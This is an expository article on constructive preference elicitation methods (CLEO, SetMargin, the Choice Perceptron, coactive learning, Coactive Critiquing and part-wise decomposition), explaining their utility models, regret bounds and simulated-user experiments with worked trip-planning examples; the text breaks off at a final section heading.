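# Constructive preference elicitation: how Andrea Passerini, Stefano Teso and Paolo Dragone's systems learn what a user wants while building it

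## The problem: recommending something that does not exist yet

Constructive preference elicitation is a family of methods in which a program assembles a custom object, such as a trip, a computer or a furnished room, and learns what the user wants from their answers along the way. It is a branch of preference elicitation, the study in artificial intelligence and decision theory of how to find out what people prefer by asking them questions. Most preference elicitation helps someone choose from a list of existing options, such as films, books or flats. Constructive methods have no such list, so the program has to build each suggestion from components.

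*Constructive Preference Elicitation* (Dragone, Teso and Passerini, 2018) begins with a tourist planning a trip to Italy. She has to decide which cities to visit and in what order, how to travel between them, how long to stay and what to do in each. With ten time slots and ten cities to choose from for each, there are ten billion possible sequences before she picks any activities. Her budget and days off rule out many of these, and her tastes determine how she ranks the rest.

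She cannot simply write those tastes down at the start. Campigotto, Battiti and Passerini (2015) point out in *Learning Modulo Theories for preference elicitation in hybrid domains* that people often find out what they want only when they see concrete proposals. A traveller seldom thinks about layover airports until she is offered a flight with a layover at one she dislikes. Writing out every preference would also take more time and effort than most people will give, and someone would still have to turn the preferences into numbers.

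Andrea Passerini, of the University of Trento in Italy, is the only person who co-wrote all the main papers. Stefano Teso worked with him in Trento and later from KU Leuven in Belgium, and Paolo Dragone worked in Trento on a scholarship from the telecoms company TIM. The work starts with CLEO, an algorithm from an August 2015 preprint by Campigotto, Battiti and Passerini. The journal version, *Learning Modulo Theories for constructive preference elicitation*, by Campigotto, Teso and colleagues, appeared only in 2021. *Constructive Preference Elicitation by Setwise Max-margin Learning* (Teso, Passerini and Viappiani, 2016) presented SetMargin, which builds a few options at a time and asks the user to compare them in pairs. Coactive Critiquing, which also asks users for their reasons, followed in 2017. The overview with the Italian tourist came out in January 2018, and AAAI, a large general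 AI conference, published two more papers that year. These were Dragone, Teso and Passerini's *Constructive Preference Elicitation over Hybrid Combinatorial Spaces*, first posted in 2017, and *Decomposition Strategies for Constructive Preference Elicitation*, by Dragone, Teso and colleagues, on building large objects part by part.

### Utility, regret and the loop

A *configuration* is a complete object assembled from components, such as a trip or a computer. A *hard constraint* is a rule that every configuration must obey regardless of the user's preferences, such as a maximum budget. A *feature* is a measurable property of a configuration that the user may care about. Features need not be components. For example, many car buyers care about speed and fuel consumption, which depend on the engine model, but few have an opinion on the model itself.

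The methods assume that each feature counts for the user by some fixed amount, its *weight*, and that the user's liking for a configuration y is the weighted sum of its features. This sum is the *utility*:

u(y) = ⟨w, φ(y)⟩ = w₁φ₁(y) + w₂φ₂(y) + … + wₙφₙ(y)

Here φ(y) is the list of feature values and w is the list of weights. The program is given the features and has to estimate the weights. Suppose the tourist cares about days by the sea (weight 3), museums (weight 1) and cost in hundreds of euros (weight −2). Trip A has four sea days and two museums and costs 500 euros, so its utility is 12 + 2 − 10 = 4. Trip B has three sea days and five museums and costs 400 euros, so its utility is 9 + 5 − 8 = 6.

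The linear form is a strong assumption, but it keeps the number of unknowns manageable. An arbitrary ranking over c options takes about c² numbers to write down, which is infeasible when c is in the billions. With the linear form, one of the trip-planning tasks in this literature needs only 127 weights, one for each feature.

*Regret* is the utility of the best possible configuration minus that of the one recommended. If trip B is the best that the constraints allow, recommending trip A has a regret of 2. The *average regret* is the mean regret over all rounds of the conversation. It matters because a user who sees poor suggestions for the first thirty rounds may well leave before seeing a good one.

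The conversation is a loop. The program starts from some guess at the weights, perhaps all zeros, and recommends the configuration that scores highest under that guess. It then asks the user a question, for instance whether she prefers trip A or trip B. In some versions, it instead asks her to improve the recommendation. The program records the preferred and rejected configurations as a pair, re-estimates the weights, and repeats the process until the user is satisfied or a set number of rounds has passed.

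The simplest way to re-estimate the weights is to add the features of the preferred configuration and subtract those of the rejected one. If the weights start at zero and the tourist picks trip B over trip A, the new weights are −1 for sea days, 3 for museums and −1 for cost. The weight for sea days is negative even though she likes the sea, because trip B had fewer sea days than trip A. One answer reflects several preferences at once, so the system needs to ask more questions to separate them.

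The program can get some weights wrong as long as the trip it scores highest is one the user would love. Campigotto and colleagues give the example of a person who objects only to three things occurring together. A program that has learned only to avoid the first of them will still find one of that person's favourite options.

### A solver in place of a catalogue

An ordinary recommender scores every item in its catalogue and returns the one with the highest score. This is infeasible with billions of candidates, so constructive methods describe the candidates by their variables and constraints and use a *solver*, which is software that finds the best configuration under the constraints without checking every one. The usual technique is mixed-integer linear programming, which handles yes/no and whole-number choices alongside continuous quantities, as long as the constraints and the quantity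 to maximise are linear.

Logical rules fit this format. If x₁ and x₂ are each 1 for "included" and 0 for "left out", then the rule "at least one of the two" becomes x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1. A rule that a given manufacturer sells only certain processors takes a similar form. The current weights define the quantity that the solver maximises. When the weights change, the solver runs again on the same constraints and may return a configuration that nobody has put together before.

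Such problems are hard in the worst case, but Dragone reports in *Constructive Recommendation* (2017) that existing solvers quickly handle ones with hundreds of variables. Defresne, Mandi and Guns build on the framework in *Preference Elicitation for Multi-objective Combinatorial Optimization with Active Learning* (2025), but object that running a solver for every question can leave the user waiting. They take their questions from a pool of solutions computed beforehand and keep the solver for the final recommendation.

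CLEO shows how much a solver makes possible. In its running example, a customer is looking for a place to build a house. Her maximum budget is a hard constraint. Her other wishes are weighted logical conditions, such as "a garden, or else a park nearby" or "close to my parents and close to the kindergarten". CLEO is not told in advance which conditions matter to her. In the experiments, it started from about 40 simple conditions and treated every combination of up to three of them as a possible feature, which gave 10,700 possible features.

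To pick out the few that count, CLEO looks for weights that minimise

‖w‖₁ + C Σ ξ²

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute sizes of the weights, and each ξ measures how far the weights fall short of ranking one answered pair correctly by a clear margin. The first term pushes most weights to exactly zero. The second lets the program disagree with an answer at a price, so an occasional slip by the user does not wreck the estimate. The constant C sets the balance between the two.

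CLEO then uses a Max-SMT solver, which handles weighted logical formulas that can include arithmetic, to produce two houses for comparison. The first is the best house under the current weights. The second is the best among those that meet at least one condition the first failed. In both houses, CLEO assigns random values to attributes not used in its current estimate, so that the user's answer can still reveal a preference it has missed.

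### Why earlier methods fall short

Regret-based elicitation keeps the set of all weights that agree with every answer so far. It recommends the configuration whose worst possible regret over that set is smallest. The advantage of this approach is a guarantee on how bad the recommendation can be. Teso and colleagues credit Craig Boutilier and others with applying the approach to configuration problems in 2006, so optimising over constraints was not new in itself.

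Each answer permanently removes part of the set of possible weights. If the tourist prefers trip A to trip B on Monday and trip B to trip A on Tuesday, no weights agree with both answers, so the set is empty and the system has no basis for a recommendation. People do contradict themselves, through inattention or fatigue or because two options are nearly equal, and a method for human users has to keep working when they do.

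Bayesian elicitation can handle an odd answer because it keeps a probability for each possible set of weights, and the answer only shifts those probabilities. The difficulty is in choosing the next question. For each candidate question, the program calculates how much each possible answer would improve its recommendation, then averages over the answers to get the question's expected value of information.

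Twenty configurations give 190 possible pairs to ask about, and Campigotto and colleagues note that the most thorough strategy of one leading Bayesian method, by Shengbo Guo and Scott Sanner, was already impractical at that size. The computer-configuration task that Teso and colleagues used has about 710,000 combinations of components, or about 250 billion pairs, before compatibility rules remove some. Approximations such as fixing one side of each pair to the current best option need less computation, but the Bayesian methods that Teso and colleagues tested still needed a list of every configuration.

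Collaborative filtering, the technique behind many film and shopping recommendations, predicts what one person will like from other people who chose the same items. But two tourists will rarely end up with exactly the same trip, so there is hardly any overlap to learn from. The 2018 overview suggests comparing users by their estimated weights instead, though this requires estimating the weights of earlier users first.

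### Testing on simulated users

Most of the evidence for these methods comes from *simulated users*, programs with known weights that answer questions in place of people. The researchers typically draw 20 sets of weights at random and run the loop with each. Because they know the true weights, they can compute the exact regret after every question, which they couldn't do with a real person. In the SetMargin tests, some users had weights drawn uniformly between 1 and 100, and others had weights drawn from a normal distribution with mean 25. Sparse versions set 80% of the weights to zero, to mimic people who care about only a few things.

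To make simulated users fallible, the researchers usually have them answer according to the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for noisy choices between two options:

P(user picks y over y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(u(y) − u(y′))))

The parameter λ measures how reliable the user is, and it equals 1 in the tests. For trips A and B above, the difference in utility is 2, so the tourist picks the better trip with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻²), or about 88%. If the utilities were equal, she would pick each trip with probability 50%.

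How noisy such a user is depends on the scale of the weights. With weights averaging 25, swapping one component for another often changes the utility by about 10 points. With a difference of 10 points, the formula gives the wrong answer about once in 22,000 questions. These users contradict themselves only when two options are almost tied, so these are fairly easy tests of robustness. CLEO's tests instead added a random error with a variance of 10 to each utility before the comparison, but there too the weights ran up to 100.

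In the housing task, with 400 simulated users per setting, CLEO needed an average of 22 questions to find the user's favourite when three conditions mattered, and 69 when nine did. Some runs got stuck on a poor early guess and further questions did not help. Its developers attributed this to uninformative questions. On a simpler task with 15 yes/no attributes, run 200 times, CLEO's average loss fell below 2% of the best utility after 26 questions, while Guo and Sanner's method was still above 22% after 50.

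Much of that last gap probably comes from the choice of simulated users, who cared about combinations of attributes. CLEO can represent such tastes, whereas Guo and Sanner's model treats each attribute as independent of the others. In general, simulated tests are good for measuring speed and the number of questions, and they can show that a method converges when its assumptions about the user are correct. But they can't test those assumptions, because the researchers built the users from them.

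Real people may differ from a simulated user with fixed weights. They may be unable to compare two ten-step trips reliably, or unwilling to answer 69 questions. Their weights may also change. In *The construction of preference*, Slovic describes research in which people seem to form preferences while answering, so that different ways of asking produce different rankings. One study that went beyond simulation, *No more ready-made deals* (2018), tested a system for assembling phone and media packages on more than 130 participants, who found its suggestions much more satisfactory than those from standard techniques on the market.

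A person's preferences also need not be a weighted sum. In *Personalized bundle recommendation using preference elicitation and the Choquet integral* (2024), Robbi, Bronzini and colleagues, including Passerini and Viappiani, argue that linear utilities miss dependencies between properties. For example, groceries that share both a warehouse and a storage method have a smaller environmental footprint together than their separate scores suggest. A linear utility can still capture this if someone supplies a feature for the combination, and CLEO does so by listing combinations in advance. But the list grows very fast, and the system cannot learn a weight for a combination that is not on it.

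## Choosing what to ask: pick the best option, or improve this one

CLEO sometimes got stuck because the answers to its questions gave it too little information. A question is wasted when the program can already predict the answer, when the two options are so alike that the user has no real preference, or when she has to study two poor options, such as trips she would never take. SetMargin and a later algorithm, the Choice Perceptron, address this by carefully selecting a few configurations and asking the user which is best. This is called a *choice query*. Coactive learning shows her a single configuration and asks for an *improvement*, a version she has made at least slightly better.

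### SetMargin: several guesses at once

Suppose the tourist has answered three questions, and her answers fit both a person who mainly wants beaches and a person who mainly wants museums. A good next question would ask her to choose between the best beach trip and the best museum trip, because either answer rules out one guess. SetMargin finds such questions by searching for k sets of weights and k configurations at the same time, where k is usually between 2 and 4. Each set of weights is a guess about the user, and each configuration is the one that scores highest under those weights.

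The solver maximises

μ − a Σ ε − b Σ ‖wᵢ‖₁ + c Σ ⟨wᵢ, φ(yᵢ)⟩

subject to two kinds of condition:

- ⟨wᵢ, φ(y₊) − φ(y₋)⟩ ≥ μ − ε, for every guess wᵢ and every past answer in which the user preferred y₊ to y₋
- ⟨wᵢ, φ(yᵢ) − φ(yⱼ)⟩ ≥ μ, for every pair of different guesses i and j

The solver makes the margin μ as large as it can. The first condition requires every guess to agree with the user's past answers by at least that margin. The second requires each configuration to score higher than the others by the same margin under its own guess, which keeps the options different from one another. The last term in the objective favors configurations that score well under their own guesses, so the user doesn't have to compare bad options.

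The ε terms are slack, which lets a guess violate one of two contradictory answers for a penalty that grows with the size of the violation. The ‖wᵢ‖₁ term is the same penalty that CLEO uses to push most weights to zero. The constants a, b and c set the balance, and SetMargin re-tunes them every five rounds by picking the values that best predict the answers it already has.

The second condition multiplies unknown weights by unknown configurations, which a linear solver can't handle. But if a feature is either 0 or 1, its product with a weight is either 0 or the weight, and a few linear inequalities can express that as long as weights are never negative. A dislike therefore has to be written as a liking for the opposite, such as "no layover". A price isn't a 0/1 feature, but it also works if it is a sum over the chosen components.

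Teso and colleagues compared SetMargin with three Bayesian methods on artificial problems with 27 and 256 configurations, small enough for the Bayesian methods to list them all. When the simulated users cared about every feature, SetMargin's recommendations were as good as the others' and took a fraction of the computing time. When 80% of the users' weights were zero, SetMargin also needed fewer questions. Only SetMargin had a penalty that favours zero weights, so this advantage depends on how many features real users care about.

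Larger values of k reduced the number of rounds, but in this version the user compared every pair on the screen, or six pairs when k is 4. k = 2 was best when measured by the number of comparisons. Sorting the options with fewer comparisons gave worse results, probably because one wrong answer disrupted the rest of the ranking.

On the computer-configuration task, SetMargin needed between 50 and 70 comparisons on average to find a computer within 10% of the best of more than 700,000. At 20 seconds each, 50 comparisons take about 17 minutes, which is a lot to ask of someone buying a laptop. The users were simulated, so the experiment didn't test whether real buyers would get bored.

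Teso and colleagues reply that a vendor could reduce the number considerably by restricting the configurations on offer. They didn't test this, because they wanted a hard benchmark. The claim is plausible, since a shop that first asks "laptop or desktop?" and "how much can you spend?" rules out most combinations with two answers. But the program still has to learn weights for the features, and the components in this test have 76 yes/no features plus the price. Restricting the configurations probably helps most when it also removes features, for instance by offering 5 processors instead of 37, but then some customers can't get the one they wanted.

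### The Choice Perceptron

SetMargin comes with no guarantee on its regret, and it cannot handle a free numerical quantity such as the length of a stay. Dragone and colleagues designed the Choice Perceptron to fix both. It keeps only one set of weights, shows k options, and updates after the user picks one:

w ← w + η (φ(chosen) − average of φ over the rejected options)

Here η is a step size. With two options and η = 1, this is the simple add-and-subtract rule of the basic loop.

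The guarantee requires only that the user is "reasonable", meaning that she is more likely to pick a better option than a worse one. Bradley–Terry users meet this condition, and so do many others. The expected average regret after T rounds, counting the best option shown in each round, is then at most

‖w\*‖ √(2β/η + 4R²) / (α√T) + 2R‖w\*‖M / T

where w\* is the user's true weights, ‖w\*‖ is their length as a vector, and R is the greatest length of any configuration's feature list. The other constants describe the questions. α measures how much an average answer teaches the program relative to the regret of the worst option shown. β measures how far the user's choices merely confirm the current estimate. M counts the rounds that the program can expect to learn nothing from.

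The first term shrinks as 1/√T, so halving it takes four times as many questions. The bound holds for any method of selecting the options, but a poor method has a tiny α, which makes the bound too loose to be useful.

To keep the constants favourable, the Choice Perceptron always shows the configuration it currently rates highest. It chooses the others by maximising a weighted average of their estimated utility and the distance between their features and those of the first option. In round t, distance has weight 1/t and utility has weight 1 − 1/t. The system therefore explores widely in early rounds, and by the tenth round utility has 90% of the weight.

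With two options per question on the 256-configuration problem, the Choice Perceptron gave better recommendations than SetMargin and ran faster. On the computer task, the Choice Perceptron beat SetMargin throughout for users with uniformly drawn weights, even with its own solver limited to 20 seconds per question. For users with normally drawn weights, SetMargin caught up after about 80 questions. Dragone and colleagues left out users with 80% zero weights, on whom SetMargin does best, so the comparison probably overstates the newer method's advantage.

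They also ran the Choice Perceptron on trips through ten cities, a task that would have given SetMargin about 300 yes/no variables and made it too slow for live use. Three options per question worked better than two. Four worked better for about 40 rounds and then considerably worse. The researchers suspected that the time limit was the cause, but raising it to 60 seconds did not help. They suggest four or five options for small objects and two or three for large ones, which are also harder for a person to compare.

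### A comparison from 2025

Defresne and colleagues re-implemented both methods and tested them against their own, which draws its questions from a pool of 10,000 ready-made solutions. Their method keeps 25 estimates of the weights and favours options that score well on average but whose scores vary between estimates. It updates the weights by finding those that make all the answers so far most probable under the Bradley–Terry model, so an answer changes the weights more when it is unexpected.

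In the experiment on the computer task, 20 simulated users each answered 100 questions, and 80% of their weights were zero. A user counted as satisfied if she was indifferent between the final recommendation and her true favourite.

| Method | Final regret (% of best utility) | Questions to get within 10% of the best | Satisfied users | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SetMargin | 4.9% | 62 | 75% | 348 s |
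| Choice Perceptron | 6.6% | 51 | 55% | 64 s |
| Defresne and colleagues | 2.2% | 50 | 80% | 4 s |

When sparse users were included, SetMargin's final recommendations were better than the Choice Perceptron's, although Defresne and colleagues had left out the Perceptron's computationally intensive step-size tuning to make the comparison more equal. The newest method recommended the best computers, but all three methods needed at least 50 questions to get within 10%. Over nine years, better algorithms had reduced the waiting time far more than the number of questions.

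Waiting time matters on harder problems. In a routing task, the program chose which stops to visit and in what order, and users weighed distance, duration, fuel, the driver's familiarity with the roads and the penalty for skipped stops. The Choice Perceptron took 52 seconds to produce one question with 20 stops, and exceeded the five-minute limit with 100. The pool method took a twentieth of a second. With 10 stops, it also reduced the number of questions from 66 to 20.

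Defresne and colleagues also confirmed how much variety matters. Their method sorts the pool into groups of similar routes and takes the two options from different groups. Without that step, both options came from the same group in 98% of pairs, the final regret rose from 0.5% to 13.5%, and the share of satisfied users fell from 100% to 40%.

### Learning from improvements

Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012) introduced coactive learning in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, using search engines as a main example. If a user clicks the second and fourth results, a ranking with those two on top would probably have suited her better. The program can learn from that improved ranking even though it is unlikely to be the best possible one.

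In each round, the program proposes the configuration with the highest utility under its current weights. The user returns an improved version, and the program updates:

w ← w + φ(improved) − φ(proposed)

To prove anything about this rule, one needs an assumption about how good the improvements are. Shivaswamy and Joachims call the user's feedback *α-informative* if each improvement gains at least a fraction α of what there was to gain:

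u(improved) − u(proposed) ≥ α (u(best) − u(proposed)) − ξ

With α = 0.2, a user whose proposed room layout is 10 points below the best possible one has to improve it by at least 2 points. The slack ξ is zero if she manages this and positive if she falls short or makes the layout worse. The program does not need to know α or ξ. The average regret over T rounds is then at most

2R‖w\*‖ / (α√T) + (1/(αT)) Σ ξ

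The proof compares how long the estimated weight vector w can get with how far it must have moved towards w\*. The program proposed the option that scored highest under w, so the improved version cannot score higher under w. An update therefore never pushes w further in the direction it already points, and the squared length of w grows by at most 4R² per round. After T rounds, the length of w is at most 2R√T.

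Each update also raises ⟨w\*, w⟩ by exactly the utility the user gained from her improvement, which is at least α times that round's regret, minus the slack. Since ⟨w\*, w⟩ cannot exceed ‖w\*‖ times the length of w, the total regret cannot grow faster than √T, apart from the slack. Dividing by αT gives the bound. Shivaswamy and Joachims also prove that no coactive learning method can improve on the 1/√T rate in general.

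### An example with four trips

For example, a three-day holiday might have three features: the number of museum days, the number of beach days, and whether the trip has both. The four possible trips are A = (3, 0, 0), B = (2, 1, 1), C = (1, 2, 1) and D = (0, 3, 0). The user's true weights are (1, 2, 3), so the utilities are 3 for A, 7 for B, 8 for C and 6 for D. The program starts with all weights at zero. When trips tie, we assume the worst case, where it proposes the one the user likes least.

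| Round | Proposal | Regret | User's improvement | New weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 5 | B | (−1, 1, 1) |
| 2 | D | 2 | C | (0, 0, 2) |
| 3 | B | 1 | C | (−1, 1, 2) |
| 4 | D | 2 | C | (0, 0, 3) |
| 5 | B | 1 | C | (−1, 1, 3) |
| 6 | C | 0 | none needed | (−1, 1, 3) |

After the first answer, the program overcorrects and proposes three days on the beach. It then switches between D and B until the weight for having both is large enough. In round 6, it finds the best trip, which it would keep proposing from then on.

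The weights are still wrong. The user likes museums, but the program has given them a weight of −1. Every trip lasts three days, so a museum day always replaces a beach day, and the program can learn only the difference between those two weights from her answers. It has estimated even that difference wrongly, as 2 instead of 1. If trip C sold out, the program would recommend D, although she prefers B. If she later planned a holiday with the option of a free day, the program would leave that day empty rather than send her to a museum.

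The total regret over six rounds is 11, an average of about 1.8. For the bound on average regret, R is 3, the length of A and D, and ‖w\*‖ is √14. The user's weakest answer was the first, which gained 4 of the 5 available points, so α is 0.8. The bound comes to about 11.5, which is uninformative because the regret on any trip is at most 5. It would take 32 rounds for the bound to fall below 5. In this example, the bound guarantees that average regret eventually approaches zero but gives no useful estimate of how soon.

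### Arranging tables and rooms

The 2018 overview by Dragone and colleagues applied coactive learning to arranging tables in a room. The program placed 6, 8 or 10 tables of two sizes, and the features included the smallest distance between two tables and the largest distance from a wall. The 20 simulated users had α = 0.2. The average regret fell to 0.04 after about 50 rounds for all three table counts, so adding tables hardly slowed the learning.

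It did slow the solver, and with 10 tables, finding the best possible layout took too long for a live conversation. So the researchers stopped the solver after a fixed time and used the best layout it had found, with a slight to moderate loss of quality.

In *Automating Layout Synthesis with Constructive Preference Elicitation* (2018), Erculiani, Dragone and colleagues lowered α to 0.1, to imitate someone with no design training, and varied the room's shape between rounds. They also added a second task, dividing a flat into up to five rooms. When they limited the solver to 5, 10 or 20 seconds, regret fell at nearly the same pace as with exact solving. In one demonstration, the program learned to line the walls of a café with small tables, and in another, to give a loft one big living room.

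They wanted a buyer to be able to furnish one flat and have the program furnish the next one to the same taste. This is harder than finding one good layout, because weights that happen to give the right answer in one room may fail in another. Changing the room during training should help by exposing these errors so they can be corrected.

The simulated users in these tests are unusually dependable. The researchers produced each improvement by having a solver search for the smallest change that gained the required fraction α. A real person who moves a table to satisfy one preference may make it harder to satisfy others without noticing.

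### Which question suits which task

Asking for an improvement works well when the user can change the object directly, such as by dragging a table or removing a wall. It also lets her introduce something the program would not have shown. If she changes only one thing, it is clearer what she was reacting to. The program needs only one solver run per round, because it doesn't have to construct a second option.

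Asking the user to choose from a list works better than asking her to improve one proposal when strict rules limit what can go together, as Dragone and colleagues point out in the Choice Perceptron paper. A customer who swaps the processor in a proposed computer may end up with one that nobody can build. Every option on a list is already valid, but she has to take in several complete objects at once, and the program needs more computation to make them worth comparing.

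### Tests with real people

All the results above come from simulated users, and Defresne and colleagues leave tests with real decision-makers to future work. There is some evidence from real people for improvements. Shivaswamy and Joachims used records of 16 undergraduates who had each answered ten questions using Google. They moved every result a student had clicked to the top of the original list, and used relevance rankings from five human assessors to check whether the new list was better. It was better about 60% of the time and worse about 10%. In most of the remaining cases, the clicks had left the order unchanged.

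About a third of the students had unknowingly received Google's top ten results in reverse order, and their clicks still gave reliable improvements. This supports the basic assumption that people can improve on a bad proposal as well as on a good one. But clicking a link takes much less effort than reworking a travel plan.

*No more ready-made deals*, the study of phone and media packages, comes closest to testing a complete constructive system. The system used coactive learning, and participants could work with it in a reasonable time and number of rounds. This suggests that asking users to improve a proposal can work for configurable products as well as for layouts.

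## When the user's criteria are missing or the object is too large

Every method described so far starts from a fixed list of features and asks about complete configurations. In the four-trip example, the program found the best trip only because someone had thought to include a feature for trips with both museums and beaches. A traveller who can easily improve a three-day trip may also struggle with a plan of 35 time slots. Coactive Critiquing deals with missing features by asking users for their reasons. PCL, a decomposition method from 2018, deals with large objects by working on one *part* at a time, such as a single day of a plan.

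### Asking for a reason

Since the early 1980s, some recommender systems have let users object to a suggestion with a *critique*, such as "this trip is too expensive", so that users can bring up criteria as they notice them. Most of these systems use critiques to filter the options and don't learn how much each critique matters. *Coactive Critiquing* (Teso, Dragone and Passerini, 2017) turns each critique into a new feature with its own weight.

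The user improves a proposal as in ordinary coactive learning, and the program sometimes asks her why the new version is better. If she answers "I prefer indoor activities during winter", the program adds a feature that shows whether a trip takes place in winter and includes an indoor activity. The new feature starts with a weight of zero, which the program changes immediately in its usual coactive update.

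Asking for a reason every time would be tiring, so the program first checks whether it can do without one. It keeps all the improvements so far and looks for weights w that satisfy

⟨w, φ(improved) − φ(proposed)⟩ > 0

for every one of them. If such weights exist, the current features can explain everything the user has done, and the program doesn't ask. If there are none, it takes this as a sign that a feature is missing.

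### The four trips without "has both"

Suppose the program knows only the number of museum days and beach days. The trips are now A = (3, 0), B = (2, 1), C = (1, 2) and D = (0, 3). The user still values trips that have both, so the utilities are still 3, 7, 8 and 6.

In round 1, the program proposes A and the user changes it to B, swapping a museum day for a beach day. This fits any weights that favour beaches. The new weights are (−1, 1), so the program proposes D in round 2. She changes it to C, swapping a beach day for a museum day, which fits only weights that favour museums. No weights fit both improvements, so the program asks her why C is better than D. She says that C has both museums and beaches.

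With the new feature, the weights become (0, 0, 1). The program then alternates between B and D until it settles on C in round 8, two rounds later than when it had the feature from the start. It doesn't ask again, because the three features can explain all her improvements.

Without the question, the program would never have proposed C. Any weighted sum of museum days and beach days is highest at one of the two extremes, or equal for all four trips. In the worst case, the program would alternate between A and D forever, with an average regret of 3.5.

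### What the guarantee leaves open

Teso and colleagues extended the regret bound for coactive learning to a growing list of features. After T rounds, the average regret is at most

2R‖w\*‖ / (α√T) + (1/(αT)) Σ (ξ + η)

Everything except η is the same as before. In each round, η is the part of the user's gain that comes from features the program doesn't have. When she changed A to B, she gained 4 points. She lost 1 for the museum day, and gained 2 for the beach day and 3 for having both. The program had features for only the first two, so η was 3.

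Once the program has acquired every feature that matters, η stays at zero and the early losses count for less and less in the average. If it never acquires them all, the extra term may not shrink. For the program that alternates between A and D, η is 3 in every round. With α = 0.8, the extra term stays at 3.75, just above the actual average regret of 3.5.

Dragone and colleagues say in their 2018 overview that the method is guaranteed to converge to an optimal solution eventually. That is true only if η averages zero or less, which depends on the user naming the right reasons. It helps to ask for the reason that contributed most, because this removes the largest missing amount first.

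### Fifty rectangles and a trip through Trentino

The first test used a grid of 100 × 100 points with 50 random rectangles. Each simulated user liked or disliked being inside each rectangle to a different degree, and the program had to find the user's favourite point. It started with 2 of the 50 rectangles as features. To avoid overstating the method's performance, the researchers had users make the smallest possible improvement. When asked for a reason, users were more likely to name features that had contributed more, but they sometimes named a minor one.

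Coactive Critiquing reached a median loss of zero after 41 rounds, when it had about 30 features. Ordinary coactive learning with all 50 features reached zero in 11 rounds, but with a fixed random selection of 20% to 80% of the features it never did. Coactive Critiquing had 14 features when it overtook the 80% version after 18 rounds.

The program needed about 28 questions to go from 2 features to about 30, so it asked for a reason in roughly two rounds out of three. That is a lot for a method meant to ask only when necessary, although users who care about 50 unrelated things are an extreme case. Asking in every round gave slightly better recommendations but took about a third more questions.

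The second test was closer to a real application. The program planned trips of 10 time slots through 10 cities with 15 kinds of activity, using public data from Trentino, the province around Trento. It started with 25 features, the time spent in each city and on each activity. It could acquire 92 more by asking, including the total cost, the time spent travelling and the number of regions visited.

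Coactive learning with 60% or more of the features at first learned faster than Coactive Critiquing. Coactive Critiquing overtook the 40% version at around round 40, and from about round 50 it did about as well as the 60% version, using about 20 acquired features compared with about 75. The fixed versions used randomly selected features, while the simulated users mostly named features that mattered to them. The results therefore show the value of asking for reasons, but not an advantage over a well-chosen list of features.

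### Mistakes and translation

The check for missing features assumes that users don't contradict themselves. If a user changes trip A to trip B and later changes B back to A, no new feature can reconcile the two changes. From then on the check fails in every round, so the program may keep asking for reasons it doesn't need.

Teso and colleagues didn't see this happen. They also tried a more sophisticated check that estimated whether noise or a missing feature was the cause, but it didn't help. However, their simulated users made only small errors, since the noise added to each weight had a standard deviation of 0.1, compared with 1 for the weights. Dragone and colleagues argue that letting people edit an object directly should keep contradictions rare, and that when they occur, the result is extra questions. That is plausible when the user is moving a table, but less so when she is planning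 a long trip and may not remember what she changed ten rounds ago.

The program can also ask too late. After the change from A to B, it inferred that the user preferred beaches to museums, although most of her gain came from having both. The more features a program starts with, the more easily it can find weights that fit a few improvements for the wrong reason.

A larger gap between the tests and real use is that the simulated users gave their critiques as ready-made formulas. They picked each feature from a hidden list, so the program never had to work out what "too touristy" meant. Teso and colleagues assumed that some interface, perhaps a form for combining attributes, would translate the user's words, and said they were working on automatic translation. A real system could mistranslate a critique and add a feature the user doesn't care about. It would then have one more weight to learn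 and still lack the feature it needed.

### One part at a time

The object can still be too large after features are added. A user who has to review a whole week's training plan to improve it may miss problems or make changes she later regrets. The solver also has more to compute as the object grows. In *Decomposition Strategies for Constructive Preference Elicitation*, Dragone and colleagues address both problems by having the program propose one part and the user improve only that part.

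Someone first has to split the object into parts and put them in order. Some features depend on a single part, such as the amount of running on Monday. Others are shared, such as having a rest day after a hard day, which depends on two neighbouring days. PCL assigns each shared feature to just one of the parts it depends on. Each round then has four steps:

1. The program chooses a part and keeps the rest of the object fixed.
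2. The solver finds the version of that part that gives the whole object the highest estimated utility.
3. The user improves the part without changing anything else.
4. The program makes the coactive update, but only for the weights of features assigned to that part.

The user needs some context to improve one part of the object. To improve Tuesday's training, she has to know whether Monday was a hard day, and perhaps how many hours she has already planned for the week. She doesn't need to see Saturday's exercises if no feature connects them to Tuesday's. But if most features connect every day to every other, she has to look at the whole week again.

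Working on one day at a time can leave the solver far fewer possibilities to consider. If each of a week's 35 slots had five possible activities, there would be about 3 × 10²⁴ possible weeks. A day with five slots has only 3,125 versions, so going through all seven days once means considering fewer than 22,000. A good solver doesn't check every possibility, but smaller problems are still usually much faster to solve.

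### Getting stuck

Because the program works in parts, it may stop at a *local optimum*, a configuration that no change to a single part can improve. For example, suppose someone is planning a weekend in Italy, and the parts are Saturday and Sunday. She can spend each day in Rome or Florence. Each day in Florence adds 1 point to the plan's value for her, and changing cities subtracts 4.

| Saturday | Sunday | Utility |
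|---|---|---|
| Rome | Rome | 0 |
| Rome | Florence | −3 |
| Florence | Rome | −3 |
| Florence | Florence | 2 |

If the program starts with Rome on both days, moving only one day to Florence makes the weekend worse. The user therefore has no improvement to offer, and the program keeps Rome, with a regret of 2, even if it has her exact weights. A program that planned the whole weekend at once would choose Florence as soon as it had the right weights.

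Designers can reduce this risk by putting closely connected decisions in the same part, such as the whole weekend in the example. But larger parts are harder to judge and slower to solve, which reduces the benefit of decomposition.

### A guarantee for parts

The guarantee for PCL covers a narrower kind of regret. It compares the proposed part with the best possible version of that part, given everything else in the object. For a user whose improvements always gain at least a fraction α of this regret, the average over T rounds is at most

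2R‖w\*‖ / (α√T) + (1/(αT)) Σ ζ

Here ζ is the utility that the user gained through shared features whose weights the program wasn't allowed to update in that round.

Suppose the feature for changing cities belongs to Sunday, and the program proposes Florence on Saturday when Sunday is already in Rome. The user changes Saturday to Rome, losing 1 point for Florence and gaining 4 for staying in one city. Those 4 points come from Sunday's feature, so ζ is 4. The program updates only Saturday's own feature, so it lowers its weight for Florence even though she likes Florence better. Her answer was sensible, but it moved the weight in the wrong direction, and the program can't learn how much she dislikes changing cities until it works on Sunday.

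The first term in the bound shrinks as the number of rounds grows, but the second shrinks only if the ζ amounts average out to zero. Dragone and colleagues' claim that the method converges depends on that condition. If shared features keep accounting for a large part of the user's gains, the bound never gets close to zero. Even if the bound does approach zero, the result may be a local optimum like the weekend in Rome.

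### A grid, a training week and a hotel

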